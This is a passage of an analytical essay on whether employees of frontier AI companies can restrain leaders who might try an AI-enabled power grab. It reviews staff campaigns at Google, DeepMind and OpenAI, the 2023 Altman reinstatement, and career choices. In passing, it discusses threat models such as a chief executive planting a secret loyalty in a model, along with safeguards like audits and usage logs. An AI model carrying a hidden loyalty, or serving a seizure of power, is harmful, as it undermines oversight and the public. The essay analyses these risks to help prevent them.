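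This seems the most promising option, but it needs at least two companies with similar abilities. If weights and training data matter as much as they did in the Marks experiment, each company would also have to show its rival some of its most valuable secrets. A chief executive with something to hide would have the strongest reason to refuse, and could cite commercial secrecy as an excuse.

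## What staff pressure has achieved at AI companies

Disputes between AI companies and their staff have so far concerned matters such as military contracts, a political donation and the dismissal of a chief executive. None has involved an attempted coup, so they show only whether employees can change their leaders' decisions on matters like these. In most of them the leaders acted legally and fairly openly, and many other employees saw nothing wrong.

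### Google's military contracts

In 2018 Google staff objected to Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyze drone footage with AI, and the company let the contract lapse. This is still the best-known victory of its kind, and later campaigns have mostly done worse, judging by *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* (Nolan, 2026) and *AI Worker Power is Near Its Peak* (Lovely).

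| Dispute | What staff wanted | Who acted, and how | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Maven, 2018 | Google to drop the contract | Thousands signed a petition and several resigned | Google did not renew it in 2019 |
| Israeli government contract, 2024 | Google to end a cloud-computing deal | Staff protested | Google fired about 50 of them and kept the deal |
| Joint letter, early 2026 | No Pentagon use of their models for mass surveillance at home or for killing without human oversight | Nearly 1,000 people at Google and over 100 at OpenAI signed | Both companies made deals with the Pentagon |
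| Letter to Google's chief executive, spring 2026 | No AI for classified work | Over 600 Google employees signed | Google agreed to classified use for "any lawful purpose" |

Even the Maven victory was limited. Palantir, which sells data analysis to armies and intelligence agencies, took over the work. Lovely notes that the Pentagon later used Anthropic's AI in classified settings through Maven. Google also promised in 2018 not to develop AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms, but it removed the promise from its website in February 2025.

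The switch to Palantir shows how little one company's staff can do when the person seeking power is a customer. A president whom Google turns down can try OpenAI or SpaceX. A chief executive who wants to put a secret loyalty into his own company's model can't take the job elsewhere so easily, so his staff's refusal would do more to stop him.

Three things help explain why the 2026 letters failed when the Maven petition succeeded. Google employees told Nolan that layoffs, cost-cutting and spending on AI had weakened their bargaining power. The letters were also small, since 600 people are less than half of one percent of Google's workforce of well over 150,000. And refusing had become expensive. After Anthropic turned down a similar deal because it wanted guarantees against domestic mass surveillance and lethal autonomous weapons, the Pentagon ordered the military and its contractors to stop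 using Anthropic's products and labeled the company a "supply chain risk", which Anthropic is challenging in court. One DeepMind researcher told Nolan that staff had only ever had influence by "making the cost to continue these controversial projects high enough". An open letter causes a company some embarrassment, but losing its government business would do it much more harm.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, led the company's refusal himself, so it doesn't count as a victory for staff pressure. In a leaked memo to employees, which Lovely quotes, he wrote that the government had offered to accept Anthropic's terms if the company deleted a phrase about "analysis of bulk acquired data". A few weeks earlier, he had warned that powerful AI might be able to list everyone who disagrees with a government.

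Such a list would be very useful to an elected leader removing the checks on his own power. The staff who signed the joint letter were therefore objecting to something fairly close to the danger Davidson worries about, and they lost. An AI system that will do anything lawful is also close to his example of one that follows any legal instruction, however wrong.

### The union drive at Google DeepMind

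In May 2026, some of DeepMind's London staff went beyond writing letters and voted to seek union recognition, which would oblige Google to bargain with them through the Communication Workers Union (CWU) and Unite. The vote was 98% in favour, but only CWU members took part, and the bid covers the whole London workforce, which Nolan put at around 1,000 people and Steinhorn later put at 1,200.

The organisers want Google to stop the US Department of Defense and the Israeli military from using its AI. They also want it to restore the 2018 promise, set up an independent ethics body, and give each employee the right to refuse work on moral grounds.

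That last demand matters most for preventing a power grab. An engineer who refuses to help with a suspicious training job now risks her career, and a contractual right to refuse would remove much of that risk.

If Google refuses, the organisers have said they might hold protests and "research strikes". Lovely, drawing on the Guardian's reporting, explains that strikers would avoid work likely to significantly improve core products such as the Gemini models, but would still make minor updates to avoid being noticed. This would be harder to detect in research than in most other work, because a manager can't easily tell whether a scientist has stopped trying or has run out of good ideas.

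A company that doesn't know it faces a strike has no reason to concede anything, so employees organizing one in secret would have to announce it without revealing who was taking part.

Google wrote to the CWU on 19 May, declining to recognise the unions voluntarily. The next day its spokesperson described the request as one to bargain "on pay, hours and holiday", according to Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026). Google did agree to talks through Acas, the state-backed conciliation service, and the union welcomed the offer in CWU's *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026). Reuters' *Google rejects UK union recognition but offers talks via conciliation body* (2026) reported that this opened a window of 20 working days, after which the unions could turn to the Central Arbitration Committee, an independent body that can force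 an employer to recognise a union.

The unions applied to the committee on 12 November. On 1 December Steinhorn wrote that staff would vote soon, but gave no date. The unions need more yes votes than no votes, and the organisers hope over half the office will take part.

Employees told Steinhorn that management first tried to argue that unions were undemocratic. It now says that a union may negotiate over holiday, pay and hours, but not over which contracts and technologies people work on. British law partly supports this position, because the statutory procedure obliges an employer to bargain only over pay, hours and holidays, and anything further needs the employer's agreement. The staff could therefore win the ballot and still have no right to refuse work on particular contracts or technologies, though a recognised union would be better placed to press for that right.

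So far the campaign has not changed any of the military contracts. The company has begun to give way on its lifelong ban on criticism, but only after Sofia Liguori disclosed the contract, rather than after a threat to strike. Google has also agreed to let a third union, Prospect, recruit at its UK offices (Stan 2026, *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters*). It agreed after a new law gave unions a right to enter workplaces, so Parliament deserves more credit for this than the staff do.

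### OpenAI's president and the super PAC

OpenAI's employees had more success in 2026, on a matter unrelated to their work. Leading the Future is a super PAC, a type of American political fund that can spend unlimited amounts on elections. It has campaigned against candidates who want stricter AI regulation, according to Yildirim (2026), in *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC*. The fund had announced that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna would give it $50 million, half in 2025 and half in 2026.

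Brockman called this a personal donation. Some employees saw it as an attempt by the company's leaders to block regulation, and in May 2026 a group of them pressed the head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, to explain how OpenAI was connected to the fund. One employee described a tense meeting to the AI policy publication Transformer for its article *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future*. The article doesn't say how many people attended or mention any threat to strike or resign.

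On 1 June OpenAI published *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026), which said that no outside political group spoke for the company. Lovely's *How employees forced OpenAI’s president to back down* (2026), a Semafor account based on internal messages, reports that the chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, had given employees a preview of the statement. Ten days after it was published, Brockman wrote to staff that he felt terrible about the fund becoming "so much of a distraction for people here" and had no plans to give more. Stan's *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (2026) adds that in July some employees promised a joint donation of over $200,000 to a competing super PAC, the Guardrails Alliance.

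The staff got a public statement, and Leading the Future did not receive $25 million it had expected. It kept the first $25 million and $50 million from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. The employees' fund was less than 1% of what Brockman had already given.

The statement also left things out. Lehane had advised on setting up the fund. Transformer found that the head of an affiliated group, Build American AI, had privately named OpenAI as one of his four funders. OpenAI and Leading the Future deny that the company ever contributed money. Employees who were pleased with the statement had no obvious way to check it.

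Semafor credits staff in its headline with forcing Brockman to back down, and the Guardrails Alliance credits pressure from both inside and outside the company. But the second donation, due in the first quarter of 2026, had already failed to arrive when employees met Lehane in May. Brockman may have been having doubts for other reasons, including bad publicity. Still, he told his staff first and apologised to them, so their opinion probably played a real part.

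He gave way even though he didn't need any employee's help to write a check. Leaders who depend on their employees for other things seem to care about employees' goodwill in general, which gives employees some influence even over decisions they have no part in.

OpenAI employees complained about the company's support for an Illinois bill that would have shielded AI companies from liability. In the weeks that followed, OpenAI dropped its support and endorsed a much stronger bill. Transformer reports this sequence of events but does not show that the complaints caused the change.

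### A letter that leaders signed too

In late July 2026, 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They did not ask anyone to slow down yet, and they made no threats. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter.

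*Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the blogger thezvi, reproduces Andrew Trask's estimate of how many people at each company signed the letter. Trask counted 546 names from Anthropic (about 10% of staff), 350 from OpenAI (about 3%) and 199 from Google and Google DeepMind (about 2%). The percentages are rough because the staff totals come from LinkedIn.

Amodei signed the letter, as did several of Anthropic's co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, so it isn't a case of employees overcoming their bosses. A chief executive can agree with the letter without giving up anything, because it calls for a government to act and says that competition makes it hard for any one company to slow down alone.

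Support from company leaders may have made signing easier. About 350 people at OpenAI signed this letter, compared with just over 100 for the earlier one on surveillance and autonomous weapons. At Google, however, nearly 1,000 people signed the earlier letter and about 200 signed this one, which shows that many people there were willing to sign something their leaders disliked.

The letter shows that employees of rival companies can organise together in public. That could be valuable if one company's leader tried to seize power and his own staff could not stop him. But the number of signatories does not indicate how many would join a campaign against their own chief executive.

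### When OpenAI's staff overruled the board

The most powerful staff revolt at an AI company helped a leader. On 17 November 2023, the board of OpenAI's controlling nonprofit dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Within days, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs, unless the board resigned and reinstated him. Ilya Sutskever, a director who had voted for the dismissal, also signed. Altman returned as chief executive within five days, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

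When the board, the formal check on the chief executive, used its main power, the staff defeated it. This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes employees will restrain their leaders.

In the employees' defence, the directors had given them very little explanation, and a law firm that later reviewed the events concluded that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. The employees were protecting a company they believed in from a decision that looked reckless, and they had no reason to think they were helping anybody seize power.

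But a board that discovered a real plot might be in much the same position, with only fragments of evidence or with evidence it could not publish for legal or security reasons. A popular chief executive could tell the staff that the directors were being irrational, and the staff would have to decide within days whom to believe. The transparency that Forethought recommends would help, because employees who already knew how the chief executive was using the company's models would not have to rely on his word.

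### Shares, loyalty and the difficulty of hiring

The 2023 threat to quit OpenAI worked because nearly all the staff joined in and had another job to go to, and the company would have been worth very little without them. None of the campaigns against leaders was nearly as strong, partly because of money. When the board dismissed Altman, employees were about to be able to sell shares in a deal that valued the company at around $86 billion. His departure put the deal in doubt, so they had a financial reason to want him back as well as their loyalty to him.

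Google has used money to keep people from leaving. In *AI Worker Power is Near Its Peak*, Lovely recounts that DeepMind's founders tried to break away in 2017, partly because they were concerned about what Google would do with their inventions. Google gave them and their staff bigger salaries and stock awards, and they stayed. Steinhorn also lists good pay and stock options among the reasons unions are rare in technology. Only 3.7% of American workers in computer and mathematical occupations belong to a union.

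Employees who own shares could have a reason to stop a power grab early, since the company might be ruined if the plot were exposed. Once the plot was well advanced, the same risk would give them a reason to keep quiet.

Trust in a founder can discourage staff from objecting as effectively as money can. A DeepMind employee told Steinhorn that people at Anthropic are "Dario-pilled", meaning that they believe in Dario Amodei and his mission more blindly than people at other companies believe in their leaders. This is the opinion of one anonymous person at a competitor, so it deserves little weight, but the general worry is reasonable. If a power grab begins with small steps, as Davidson expects, people who admire the leader will find a good explanation for each one. The same employee said that some Anthropic staff were becoming interested in organising, partly because of corporate governance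 issues that would centralise power. That concern is more relevant to AI-enabled coups than anything in the disputes at Google or OpenAI.

Accounts differ on how replaceable the staff are. Nolan's sources at Google thought layoffs across the industry had weakened employees' position. Steinhorn's sources at DeepMind said the company worried so much about losing researchers that it had not laid anyone off in years. Both may be right, because a company can have too many employees overall and still badly need the few hundred who know how to train its best model. A letter from 100 of those people might worry Google more than one from 600 employees across the business. Anyone plotting a power grab would also need their help, at least until AI can do their jobs, which is why some organisers want a union now.

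### Working inside or outside

Davidson told 80,000 Hours that frontier AI companies are the best place to work on the risk of AI-enabled coups. The companies themselves have to build most of the safeguards he wants, such as approval rules for large training jobs, logs of how executives use the models, and audits for secret loyalties. Somebody on the security team can help write those rules while they are still uncontroversial, whereas an outsider can only recommend them.

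80,000 Hours is more cautious in its general career advice. It says that some jobs at leading AI companies do a lot of good and that others may do harm, especially those that speed up the development of the most capable models. This matters for power grabs because a researcher who joins to keep watch on the leadership, but spends the day automating AI research, is helping to replace the staff who could keep that watch.

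There are good arguments for leaving AI companies or never joining them. People who leave can speak more freely, and a resignation attracts more attention than an internal memo. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) covered Liguori's departure, and within weeks Google was under pressure over contract terms that staff had tolerated for years. People who never join don't have shares to protect or a chief executive to please. Forethought's plan also needs legislators and independent auditors who understand the technology, and they have to work outside the companies.

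Resigning works only once, and it changes who is left. Suppose only five people in a team of fifty would report a plot to seize power. If those five resign over a military contract, the team loses a tenth of its members but everyone who would have reported a later plot, so a leader might welcome their resignations.

A person who worries mainly about power grabs should probably take a job at an AI company if it involves security, auditing or control over who uses the models, but be much more reluctant to take one that speeds up automation. They should also follow Davidson's advice to decide in advance what would make them blow the whistle, and tell a friend outside the company what they decided, because it will be harder to think clearly about this after a few years of receiving company stock.
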